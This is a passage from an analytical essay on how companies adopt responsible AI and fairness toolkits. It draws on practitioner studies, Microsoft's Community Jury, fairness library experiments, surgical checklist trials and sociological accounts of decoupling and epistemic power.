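An organization can reduce its risk without reducing the harm it causes. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 300 people in a small town. They are just as badly off whether or not anyone finds out, but the lender's risk depends on whether they are likely to complain, so it can shrink without a single applicant getting a loan. Wong and colleagues note that toolkit makers who write about harm often acknowledge what particular groups have already suffered, while those who write about risk look ahead to what might go wrong for the organization.

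Makers also appeal to rules that companies already accept. Audit-AI's makers, for example, had in mind employers worried about American hiring regulators. In its Harms Modeling exercise, Microsoft invokes human rights and mentions its partnership with the United Nations. This suits large technology companies, many of which have human rights commitments and some way of assessing their effects on rights. Such commitments don't guarantee much. Wong and colleagues cite a 2019 UN report according to which big technology companies "operate in an almost human rights-free zone". Other makers use the phrase "responsible innovation" without discussing whom the company is responsible to.

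Microsoft also tells builders that their work is global. This is true of Microsoft's own work, and it may remind a designer in Seattle to think about users in Lagos. But the claim implies that values such as fairness mean much the same everywhere, and it doesn't fit a credit union that lends in one county and mostly needs to know about that county.

Wong and colleagues don't count how many toolkits use each justification, so their examples show the range and not which is most common.

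### Business language as a tactic and as a limit

The language of risk and opportunity in these toolkits can be read charitably as a tactic for getting resources. A company with no budget for ethics may have a large one for avoiding lawsuits, and a toolkit that frames ethical problems as risks gives its users a claim on that money.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, describes a data scientist who had tried several times to introduce a fairness checklist and been rejected by the company each time. But the company's managers took privacy very seriously, and every product team already had to answer ten privacy questions before a launch. The data scientist made allies in the privacy team and added some fairness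 questions to the form. Teams didn't need persuading to fill it in, because no product could launch without it, and people from other teams began getting in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

This is "piggybacking". A product manager in the same study also did it, adding small things to the privacy process to avoid arguing for a new one. Piggybacking only works where a process already exists. Nine of the 17 companies had at least 25,000 employees, whereas a firm of 20 people may not have a privacy form at all.

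Deng and colleagues found similar tactics throughout their 2026 review of industry studies. Practitioners reported winning support by citing the company's reputation, customer requests for a more transparent product, or regulation. Citing regulation worked especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

The less friendly reading is that business language limits what can count as an ethical problem. If the reason to do ethics is that it is good for business, there is no reason to address a harm that is also good for business. Wong and colleagues worry that companies will use the language of risk to avoid asking whether the pursuit of profit is itself the cause of the harm. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's work on industrial safety, which describes slow oil leaks that went ignored because they existed "physically, but not in any organizationally cognizable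 form". The 300 refused applicants are in much the same position if none of the lender's forms would record them.

Some evidence supports this reading too. Practitioners in many of the studies in the 2026 review thought that arguments from profit tended to produce surface-level compliance. Some researchers described companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. The data scientist with the privacy form also thought the arrangement might not last, and wanted senior managers to give fairness its own resources. Two of the reviewed studies suggest that staff also need a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail.

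Both readings seem right, and which one applies to a given toolkit depends on where it uses the business argument. On the privacy form, the business argument got the fairness questions in front of product teams, but the questions were still about people the product might harm. In a worksheet that ranks each harm by its likely cost to the company, the business argument also decides the answers. An analyst can test a toolkit by inventing a harm that would cost the company nothing, such as the 300 refusals, and following it through the steps. If it drops off the list before anyone with authority sees it, the makers have let business language limit which ethical concerns are considered.

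### Microsoft's Community Jury

Community Jury is a good example because it requires more of an organization than a code library does. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, a page for developers, describes it as a technique in which people affected by a technology learn about a project from experts, deliberate together and give feedback on how the product should be used and designed. According to the OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit*, a catalogue entry on the guide, a Community Jury differs from a focus group because participants hear directly from the product team and work out solutions with the team.

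The table combines these two descriptions with the passages that Wong and colleagues quote from the guide. "Not given" means only that the point can't be determined from these accounts. The full guide may give more detail, but the organization still has to find the people and the money.

| Point | What the accounts specify | What the organization has to provide or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Early enough for feedback on uses and design | Whether the schedule leaves time to change anything |
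| Recruitment | People directly and indirectly affected, representative of the community where the technology will be deployed | Which community that is, and who will find them and invite them |
| Pay | Not given | How much to pay, and from whose budget |
| Length | Not given | How long jurors and staff can spare |
| Experts | Members of the product team | Their time, and permission to describe an unreleased product to strangers |
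| Moderator | A "neutral" user researcher | Whether the company employs one, and whether jurors will regard an employee as neutral |
| Result | Feedback, areas of agreement and shared solutions | Who must reply to the jury, and who can change or stop the product |

The assumed organization is fairly rich, with user researchers, product experts who can leave their desks, and decision-makers who will come to hear from the public, since the OECD lists that contact among the benefits. It also has a product that both sides can agree on. The OECD lists consensus as another benefit, which is reasonable if the jurors dislike the wording of the lender's refusal letters. But if they think no model should refuse a loan without a human review, and the lender's whole plan is to save the cost of those reviews, there may be no common ground.

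Recruitment is the hardest item in the table. Wong and colleagues judged that Microsoft gives no guidance on identifying particular stakeholders or working with them afterwards. The lender could easily email its current customers to invite them, but the people it has refused matter more here, and they have the least reason to help it.

Microsoft says that the method is adapted from the citizen jury, which public bodies use to consult residents, so the older method gives some idea of what is involved. *Citizens Juries* (2019), the Local Government Association's guide for British councils, describes a jury of 12 to 24 people who meet for two to five days and receive a small payment. That comes to 24 to 120 days of jurors' time, not counting staff time. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends about 8 to 12 jurors, but also tells organizers to allow time for hiring a facilitator, preparing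 background papers and contacting experts.

The more important difference is what the sponsor must do with the jury's conclusions. In the British guide the jurors give a verdict, and the EPA says that the sponsor must follow the recommendations or explain why not. Neither Microsoft's short description nor the OECD's includes such a duty, so the lender's jury could recommend scrapping the model and the product team could launch it anyway without explaining why.

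It isn't clear how many organizations have held a Community Jury. Microsoft presented the whole set of practices as an early-stage effort, shared for feedback, and nobody had added a use case to the OECD's entry. By May 2026 Microsoft had renamed the page "responsible engineering". The page still listed Harms Modeling, which a product team can do by itself, but no longer mentioned Community Jury, which needs outsiders, though Microsoft may well still run juries.

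### The companies that researchers have studied

In an early study of what companies are like for people who do this work, Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 companies to learn what would help or hinder such a checklist. They thought it could formalize improvised efforts and support individuals who had been pushing for fairness alone. But they also found, according to Wong and colleagues' summary, that pressure to ship products quickly discouraged people from raising concerns. A checklist item on possible harms assumes a company where people can give an awkward answer without damaging their careers, and many of these practitioners didn't work in one.

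That study is now dated because it describes companies before generative AI. The broadest evidence since then is the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 studies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it, and two ran controlled experiments.

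More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The details match the four permissions closely:

- **Time.** Practitioners often had to work within schedules set by the teams building the model or the product, which left room for only a superficial check for bias.
- **Money.** Responsible AI teams were short of staff, especially designers, policy specialists and people who work with users. A Community Jury needs exactly those people.
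- **Data.** Restrictions on collecting demographic information made it hard to recruit people from particular groups, and in healthcare, privacy rules kept developers from sharing data with clinicians.
- **Delay.** People who argued for work that would cost money or postpone a launch often met resistance from senior managers.

Bringing in outsiders was difficult for the same reasons. Some teams wanted domain experts to evaluate a model but gave up because the experts were too expensive or weren't available in time. Managers were also reluctant to show unreleased features to members of the public without clear rules for doing so. These problems would prevent many teams from holding a Community Jury.

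When a company doesn't set aside time for this work, committed employees sometimes do it in their own. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, an engineer at a small start-up kept getting the same questions about fairness from coworkers, so she wrote a crash course in her spare time. The company then used it to train new employees. Most of the organizations in that study didn't count fairness work in annual evaluations. A toolkit can therefore appear to work in a company that gives employees no time or credit for using it, and then fall out of use when the person doing the work in the evenings leaves.

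The 120 studies are strong evidence of how this work looks to the people who do it, but weaker evidence of how companies divide their budgets, because almost everyone thinks their own department needs more staff, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The review also draws on a small research community. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion, and the search began with 45 papers they already knew. Microsoft employees had little to gain from reporting that companies neglect this work, so the affiliation is not a strong reason to doubt the main finding. The review's figures on where participants came from contradict each other, so we can't use them to judge how far the findings apply outside the United States and Europe.

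Some companies have moved closer to the organization that toolkit makers imagine. Since 2023, according to Deng and colleagues, researchers have increasingly found dedicated responsible AI jobs, cross-department oversight committees, and a few employers that count good documentation in performance targets. But studies from 2024 and 2025 still reported big differences in staffing between responsible AI teams and the teams building the models.

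Start-ups have a harder time using toolkits than large companies do, because a firm that may soon run out of money has little patience for a bias assessment. One advantage is that, in principle, the founder of a ten-person lender can approve the time, money, data and delay herself, whereas a team at a large bank may need months to find out who can approve a delay. But the founder also has the most to lose if the launch slips.

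## Checking the reading against what people do

An analyst who has worked out a toolkit's imagined user, prescribed routine and site of use can predict how people will work with it, but cannot confirm the prediction from the toolkit itself. Even a filled-in copy is poor evidence of how people used it. If the lender's files contain Deon's 21 questions with every box ticked, they would look the same whether the team spent an afternoon arguing about the questions or one data scientist ticked every box five minutes before the release.

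The anthropologist Lucy Suchman explained why people depart from instructions even when they are trying to follow them. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she argued that a plan is a resource for action but doesn't determine it. She gives the example of a canoeist who stops above some rapids to choose a route. Once the canoe is moving, the canoeist has to rely on skill to respond to the current. Planning still helps, because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

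Suchman's main evidence came from Xerox, where she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it treated whatever people did as a step in that plan. It could detect events such as a button press, but not the users' conversation. When people misunderstood an instruction, their next action sometimes matched the plan anyway, and the system moved on. Someone using a checklist can go wrong in the same way, for example by misreading "users" in Deon's question about redress and answering yes.

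Brian Pentland and Martha Feldman, who study organizations, made a related point in a 2008 article about "the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". They distinguish a written procedure, which is an artifact, from a routine, which exists in what people do. They also separate people's general idea of a routine from its particular performances. At the lender, the checklist is the artifact, the general idea might be that "we do an ethics check before every release", and one performance might be the check in March, when the product manager was ill and nobody replaced her. An analyst who copies out a toolkit's steps has described only the artifact. Asking staff how the check usually goes will bring out the general idea, but to learn what happened in March, the analyst has to ask about that check specifically.

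### Programmers trying out fairness libraries

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners use fairness toolkits on a set task. They recruited people who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded, 11 finished the study. Each received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to predict who needed extra tutoring. Then, in a one-hour interview, they explored Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried it on their model while thinking aloud.

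Seven participants first treated the task as regression, or predicting a number such as a grade. Both libraries gave more help with classification, or sorting students into groups, such as those who need tutoring and those who don't. Five of the seven switched to classification, and one explained that this made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example. Only two participants in the whole study objected to letting a toolkit decide the type of problem. The switch could matter to a school because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which students are furthest behind, as a predicted grade would.

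Other mistakes came from the participants' own beliefs. Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether the remaining data might reveal the same information. A lender that deletes an applicant's sex may still have her occupation and history of part-time work, from which a model can often predict her sex.

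Most participants also copied code straight from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through what the choice of metrics and sensitive features would imply. Few readers of IBM's warning about the limits of its metrics would have predicted this.

An accompanying survey, like the interviews, suggests that people work in haste. Of 24 people who answered the question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. Only five of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness. The samples are small. Of the 71 people who started the survey, 21 finished, and those who gave up may have known less about the subject.

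Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, used the same two libraries with 30 practitioners to find out whether experience made a difference. All of them worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten with no practical experience of fairness work then had a tutorial on one of the libraries and did a second task, predicting how much medical care people would use.

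The tutorial seemed to help. In the first task, the ten beginners didn't naturally think about fairness. In the second, they discussed how their model's results might be unfair and weighed different measures of fairness against accuracy.

However, many participants ran every fairness metric the libraries offered without considering what each one meant, and accepted the model if certain values, often arbitrary ones, looked good enough. Six of the ten beginners did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the eleven with a lot.

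Running every metric doesn't settle whether a model is fair, because the metrics measure different things. The lender's model could approve men and women at the same rate and still refuse more women than men who would have repaid. A team that reports both results without deciding which matters more can cite whichever one makes the model look fair.

Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between Fairlearn users and AI Fairness 360 users in how they thought about harm. Who the participants had learned from seemed to matter more. All ten who had dealt with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the case, while half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without thinking about what it meant. The groups are small, and people who seek out researchers may be more careful to begin with.

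These results complicate the idea of an imagined user, because the skills a toolkit requires show only who could use it well. Anyone who can install a code library can run it, so people without those skills can finish every step and get a result that looks the same as an expert's.

### Guidebooks and checklists at work

Google's People + AI Guidebook gives product teams advice on designing with AI. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners about it for *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023). The practitioners used the guidebook for design problems, but also to teach colleagues, communicate with people in other jobs and write their own companies' guides. They wanted more help with the early stages, when a team is still deciding what problem to solve.

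Four of the five authors worked at Google, so any praise for the guidebook deserves some caution. The educational uses are still easy to believe, since 32 of 39 people in the fairness toolkit survey said they would probably explore such a toolkit to learn the concepts. An analyst who read only the guidebook would expect product teams to use it, and might not think to look for it in training sessions for new employees.

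*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed account of how people fit a toolkit to their own workplace. It studies the AI fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues published in 2020, which covers six phases of an AI system's development and use, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. The 2024 team asked 13 practitioners from seven organizations to adapt the checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud, and to draw storyboards of how this adaptation had happened or would happen at work.

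They treat this fitting as articulation work, a term they take from the sociologist Anselm Strauss. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain it by contrast with production work. In a laboratory, running an experiment is production work, while planning, scheduling and coordinating to make the experiment possible is articulation work. For a fairness checklist, the practitioners described several kinds:

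- **Choosing items.** One participant, who advised healthcare organizations, added a rule about protected patient information.
- **Rearranging them.** A policy specialist wanted to group the items by theme, because the same issue can come up at different times.
- **Turning questions into tasks.** The same specialist loved the item about who gains or loses power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it.
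- **Finding a place for them.** Project management software suits tasks that people finish once, whereas a team may have to repeat a fairness check throughout a project.
- **Getting approval.** Participants often didn't know who should decide whether an item was complete, or whether a project could go ahead after a bad result.

Checklist makers often have data scientists in mind, but the participants mostly expected project or product managers to adapt the checklists, because managers already handled compliance. The managers would then have to ask data scientists which items applied. So a prediction based on the checklist could be right about the steps but wrong about who carries them out.

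Adapting a checklist can also be useful in itself. The healthcare adviser's team usually discusses the ethics checklist at the start of a project, sometimes as part of a half-day meeting. If someone later asks why a model includes race or gender, the team can point to that discussion, where it agreed it needed the data to measure differences between groups.

An adapted template can have gaps of its own. Madaio and colleagues retell the story of a team that filled in a Data Card, a template for describing a dataset, then reused its modified template for a second dataset that seemed similar. The modified template lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset. An analyst who studies only the original template would miss this problem.

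Only three of the 13 participants had already used this checklist, and a fourth had used Deon. The others were mostly describing what they would do, which may be more orderly than what they would manage when busy. The researchers were also studying their own checklist, but this probably made little difference because much of what they reported was problems with it.

Toolkits sometimes leave nearly all the difficulty to the user. Many, for example, tell people to write down their assumptions. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners and found that they disagreed about what an assumption was, dealt with assumptions reactively and recorded them vaguely. Someone at the lender might fill in the box with "the data are representative", meaning that they match last year's applicants, while a colleague takes it to mean that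 they match the town.

### What changed after 2022

The studies of programmers are now partly out of date. In their 2026 review of industry research, Deng and colleagues report that practitioners before 2022 knew little about fairness libraries, and that many first heard of them when researchers showed them one. Since 2023, more practitioners have used such tools and adapted them to their own work. Some developers now test for fairness out of habit, especially where their employers help them learn the tools.

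The evidence for this change is weaker than you would expect from the number of studies, because researchers recruited different kinds of people. The 2022 study of fairness toolkits accepted only people who had never used one. Balayn and colleagues advertised on the libraries' own chat channels, among other places, and two thirds of their participants already used the libraries. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show how common the libraries had become.

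The review also cites the checklist study as evidence that practitioners now customize checklists and build them into their work, although most of the study's 13 practitioners had never used that checklist. Vaast's research is better evidence of change, because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw companies paying more attention to AI ethics. But that is evidence of awareness, not of toolkit use. Adoption has probably grown, since many later studies include people who already use these tools, but it isn't clear by how much.

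In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model, and used them to explain away suspicious behavior. The review found the same pattern in research from 2023 to 2025.

More than 100 of the 161 studies describe the tools, policies or guidelines as too general. Hospitals want tools that account for clinical guidelines, lenders must follow fair lending laws that limit what they may ask applicants, and companies that make chatbots want to check whole conversations rather than single answers. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply big technology firms' guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

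Adoption has grown while this complaint has persisted. More use should produce more complaints, because people have to try a toolkit before they can complain that it doesn't fit. The figure of 100 covers studies from every year since 2019, so it can't show whether toolkits now suit their users better. Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of machine learning, and fit could be a bigger problem for generative AI, where one model may serve a bank, a school and a clinic.

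If each team adapts general tools in its own way, practices should vary a lot between teams. Consistent with this, Balayn and Gadiraju find in *Harmful Impacts of ML* that developers have no standard set of concerns or ways of addressing them.

### Who does the fitting

Researchers can interpret this adaptation in two ways. One is that scripts are weak. People skip stages, regroup items and turn a design guide into training material, much as the electrician in French Polynesia bypassed the solar kit's control device. If so, close readers of toolkits may overestimate how much the documents matter. The other is that makers leave their toolkits unfinished and users have to finish them. Madaio and colleagues point out that makers often explain in detail how to use a toolkit but tell people to customize it without specifying how or who should do it.

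How strongly a toolkit's script constrains people seems to depend partly on whether the toolkit is a document or software. The people who adapted the checklist moved its items around freely, while five of seven programmers changed their problem to suit the code. Anyone can delete a line from a document, but adding support for regression to a fairness library takes a skilled programmer and probably several days.

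There is good evidence that users take on extra work. In their 2023 study of collaboration on AI fairness, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners went beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to people in other roles and to reconcile different ways of measuring it. The practitioners were frustrated that others often didn't see this work.

Whether the work is unpaid is less clear. Most of these people have salaries, so a product manager who spends a morning rewriting a checklist is paid for it. Her employer may not know she spends time on this, and so may not schedule time for it. Some people do the work in their evenings, when it is unpaid. The studies rely mostly on interviews, so they don't show how many hours the work takes.

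Toolkit makers couldn't do all of this work, since only the lender knows who approves its releases. But a rule about patient privacy is much the same for every American hospital, and if 50 hospitals each add it to the same checklist, 49 of them are repeating work. For each change, an analyst can ask whether another organization in the same industry would have made it too. If so, the toolkit makers probably could have done the job once instead of leaving it to each organization.

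The two interpretations are compatible, because people can be free to depart from a script and still have to do extra work when they depart from it. This is harder for some than for others. Fahimi and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Joan Fujimura, explain that spare resources and a clear division of labor make articulation work easier, while uncertainty adds to it. A large bank with a responsible AI team can rewrite a checklist to suit itself. A start-up with one overworked data scientist is more likely to copy the example code or give up on the toolkit. A script's strength can therefore vary between companies, and the people with the least time are the most likely to follow it to the letter.

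### Interviews, observation and simulated tasks

Researchers have several ways to find out what people do with a toolkit, and each is misleading in its own way.

| Method | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, disagreements, and events spread over months | People forget, tidy up the story, or describe what they would do |
| Observation at work | Shortcuts and handovers that people no longer notice | People may take more care when someone is watching, and the companies that let researchers in may be unusual |
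| Simulated tasks | Mistakes that people wouldn't report, and differences between people facing the same problem | There are no colleagues, no customers and little at stake, and the researchers choose the toolkit |

The tutoring task probably exaggerated the mistakes people make alone. Several participants wanted to consult experts, and one said they would talk to education and legal specialists before building any model. At work, a lawyer might have questioned the decision to remove sex from the data. But the task may also have understated the problem, because at work nobody would have set aside an hour for fairness.

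Interviewers can also change what they are studying. One beginner in Balayn and colleagues' study said the discussion had changed their view of harm more than the toolkit had, because the researchers' questions pointed to problems the beginner would have missed. The study had no comparison group that did both tasks without the tutorial in between, so the improvement may have come partly from the questions or from practice. Woolgar's colleagues had a similar problem when they kept telling their test subjects how to behave like users.

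Observation would settle many of these doubts, but it is rare in this research. Madaio and colleagues used interviews and storyboards instead, and recommended watching teams over time. The 2022 study of fairness toolkits also calls for long-term research inside companies.

An analyst with limited access can still do a fairly good check on one finished project. She can collect its completed checklist, meeting invitations and task log, then ask each person separately what happened at each step, who did any work that the instructions leave out, and how long it took. It helps to leave questions about how things usually go until the end, because people tend to answer them with the official version.

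Differences between the accounts are often the most useful result. If the log shows that someone closed the fairness item 11 minutes after opening it, perhaps nobody did the work. Or the team may have settled the question a month earlier at its first meeting, in which case the discussion the checklist's makers hoped for took place but the log doesn't show it.

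## Judging whether a toolkit changed the organization

Suppose the check on the lender's finished project goes well, and the log, the invitations and the interviews all agree that the team worked through the toolkit properly. The analyst still doesn't know whether the toolkit made a difference, because it could have done so in four ways:

1. **Use:** people carried out the steps.
2. **Noticing:** people saw a problem they would otherwise have missed, or saw it sooner.
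3. **Decision:** the company changed, delayed or dropped the product as a result.
4. **Benefit:** people outside the company ended up better off, for example because the lender wrongly refused fewer applicants.

Each outcome needs its own evidence. A log and a few interviews can show that people used the toolkit. Showing that it helped them notice a problem requires a comparison with people who didn't have it, since a good data scientist might have spotted the gap between men and women anyway. To show that a decision changed, the analyst has to know what the company had planned beforehand, ideally from a dated release schedule. It is hardest to show that anyone benefited, since approvals might rise just because interest rates fell.

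The outcomes don't always come in this order. A toolkit can change a decision without anyone using it. For example, an executive who hears that every release now needs a fairness test may drop a doubtful model before anyone runs the test.

### What evaluations of responsible AI tools measure

Most published evaluations test only whether people can use a tool. For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) chose a varied set of 27 tools from 243 they had found in late 2022, and read 37 publications about them. They distinguish usability, how easily particular people can use a tool, from effectiveness, whether using it in a given setting causes the result its makers want. Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly. In three others, the developers describe their experience with their own tool. For seven of the 27 tools,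 Berman and colleagues found no evidence of use.

Many evaluators rely on simulated tasks, usually with one person and a public dataset. One study simulated teamwork, but only by having participants play the decision-maker and read a notebook of analysis that a colleague had supposedly written.

Usability can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many makers want their tools to fit into the way people already work, and some promise that users will write little or no code. But they make these tools because the usual way of working produces unfair systems. A checklist that takes two minutes and never delays a release would do very well in a usability test, even if it changed nothing about how people work.

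Berman and colleagues read only public documents, so companies may have better evaluations that they have not published. Experiments are still rare, and in their 2026 review Deng and colleagues urge researchers to stop cataloguing the same problems and start testing remedies in working companies.

The best experimental evidence is about whether toolkits help people notice ethical problems. Karen Boyd's 2021 paper, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, tests a datasheet, a structured description of who collected a dataset, why, and from whom. Boyd asked 23 participants to think aloud while using a dataset for a machine learning task. The dataset had ethical problems deliberately built into it. Eleven participants also received a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12,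 though people without a datasheet noticed problems too.

The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than most of the research on fairness libraries. But the study was small, its participants worked alone, and Boyd gave them the datasheet. At the lender, somebody would have to write one, possibly years after the people who collected the data had left. The Farsight study, in which developers got better at identifying harms on their own, also measured what people noticed. Neither experiment could show whether an employer would have acted on it.

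Berman and colleagues suggest writing out a tool's theory of change as a series of if-then statements and testing each one. A datasheet's theory of change might be that if a dataset's creators record its limits and others read the record before choosing data, teams will stop using datasets for unsuitable purposes. Boyd's result supports the second condition, since participants read the datasheet.

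A company could test the later links by staggering the introduction of a toolkit. If the lender has 20 product teams, it could give the toolkit to 10 this quarter and the rest next quarter, then compare how many releases each group changed or delayed. The experiment would be messy, because toolkits get updated halfway through and people move between teams, but Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials in schools despite similar problems. The lack of agreement on what to count is a bigger obstacle.

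### What happened with surgical checklists

Surgeons have a much better measure in patient survival. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is similar to a pre-release checklist. The team pauses before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

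Two large studies of surgical safety checklists in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had very different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied the introduction of a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

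| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

The Ontario result doesn't show that the checklist had no effect. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That interval rules out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but it is compatible with a fifth fewer deaths, which would be a large benefit from a one-page checklist.

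Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference:

- **No comparison hospitals.** Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care during a study. The Ontario study has the same weakness.
- **Room to improve.** Deaths at the four hospitals in poorer places fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. At the four in richer places they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be chance. Ontario's hospitals started out closer to the second group.
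- **How the checklist arrived.** The eight hospitals joined a study, with local teams who trained the staff and showed them where their own care fell short. Ontario's government required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial alongside the study that many of them probably hadn't really used it.
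- **Time.** Three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits.

A later trial supports the explanation based on how hospitals introduced the checklist. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using those still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, though the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. Norway is a rich country, so poor starting conditions can't be the whole explanation for the checklist's success elsewhere. Most plausibly, the checklist helps when a hospital puts effort into introducing it, and achieves much less when staff are simply ordered to use it.

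Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges, as a measure between use of the checklist and benefit to patients. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. An AI company could adopt this kind of measure more easily than a death count. The lender could record, for example, for how many releases a named person reviewed the refusals by hand.

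A lender can't easily measure whether a fairness checklist helps, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid and so can't simply count its wrongful refusals. It also has less evidence for its checklist items than a surgeon does. Long before antibiotics appeared on surgical checklists, researchers had shown that giving them before an operation prevents infections, but there is no comparable evidence that asking a team whether it has considered fairness prevents unfair lending.

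### Paperwork, or permission to speak

Leape's explanation for Ontario fits an older idea in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and that having the procedures brings legitimacy and resources. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organization keeps it on paper and carries on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also expected such organizations to avoid close inspection, since it would show that the procedures weren't being followed.

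The strongest evidence comes from research outside AI. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of this research, companies built compliance structures that courts came to accept as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices hadn't changed. Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy compliance. The evidence for AI comes mostly from practitioners' reports. Many practitioners in the 2026 review feared their own ethics reviews were turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues think "symbolic compliance" may already be emerging as companies add committees and mandatory checklists.

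Katie Shilton describes a more hopeful case in *Values Levers: Building Ethics into Design* (2013). She spent an extended period in a university laboratory that made phone applications for collecting data about people's daily lives, and noticed that certain ordinary work practices, which she calls values levers, got the engineers talking about values. One was self-testing. Engineers who tried the software had to look at a record of their own movements, and privacy became a topic for the whole team. Another was meeting the requirements of outside institutions, which gave people a reason to raise questions that might otherwise have seemed off the subject.

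Shilton's evidence is good because she watched these conversations and saw the team turn some of the values into design requirements. But the laboratory had no investors or launch date, and Shilton was there partly to advocate for ethics, so she probably caused some of the effect. In a 2019 study, she and Daniel Greene found that routine steps in making phone apps also prompted privacy discussions on commercial developers' forums. That study covers ordinary commercial work, but only what the developers discussed, not what they then built.

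A toolkit can help change an organization by making a question part of somebody's job, as the fairness questions on the privacy form did. Madaio and colleagues' 2020 research suggests that a checklist can also help people who fear that speaking up will hurt their careers.

Both accounts can be true of the same form in the same company, perhaps in different departments. An analyst can look for signs of each by asking when an answer on the form last delayed or changed a release. If nobody can think of a case in the past two years, decoupling is more likely, although a team that fixes its problems before filling in the form would also have nothing to report. The analyst can also ask who speaks in the meeting about the form. If junior staff raise objections there that they raise nowhere else, the form is working as a lever.

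### Whose complaints count

A practice that prompts ethical discussion can make some concerns easier to raise than others. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with people who work in technology, from researchers and developers to activists. Widder argues that ethics work has gained respect in technical workplaces by resembling engineering, with numbers, automation and standard formats such as model cards. As a result, concerns based on someone's own experience can seem less legitimate.

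One engineer in the study was bothered that filling in a model card was "subjective", because a colleague might answer the same questions differently. So his team built software to calculate as many of the answers as possible, and he wasn't sure a person was needed for the rest. But differing answers are what make a model card useful to someone who wants it to start an argument.

Another participant was the only woman of color on a team making virtual reality software. The software showed users a pair of white hands, and she asked for a choice of skin colors. She first cited research on how diversity brings customers back, then explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. Her team told her nobody had asked for that option and made the hands grey.

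This second case is good evidence that teams dismiss personal complaints, but her account doesn't involve a toolkit, so it is weak evidence that standardized methods cause the dismissal. Widder didn't compare workplaces that use such methods with others that don't. Some participants also came to the study after their employers had ignored their concerns, so the interviews probably include more failures than a typical workplace would. Widder also acknowledges that numbers can be powerful. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how much worse facial recognition worked for some skin types and genders, and witnesses have cited their results in testimony to the US Congress.

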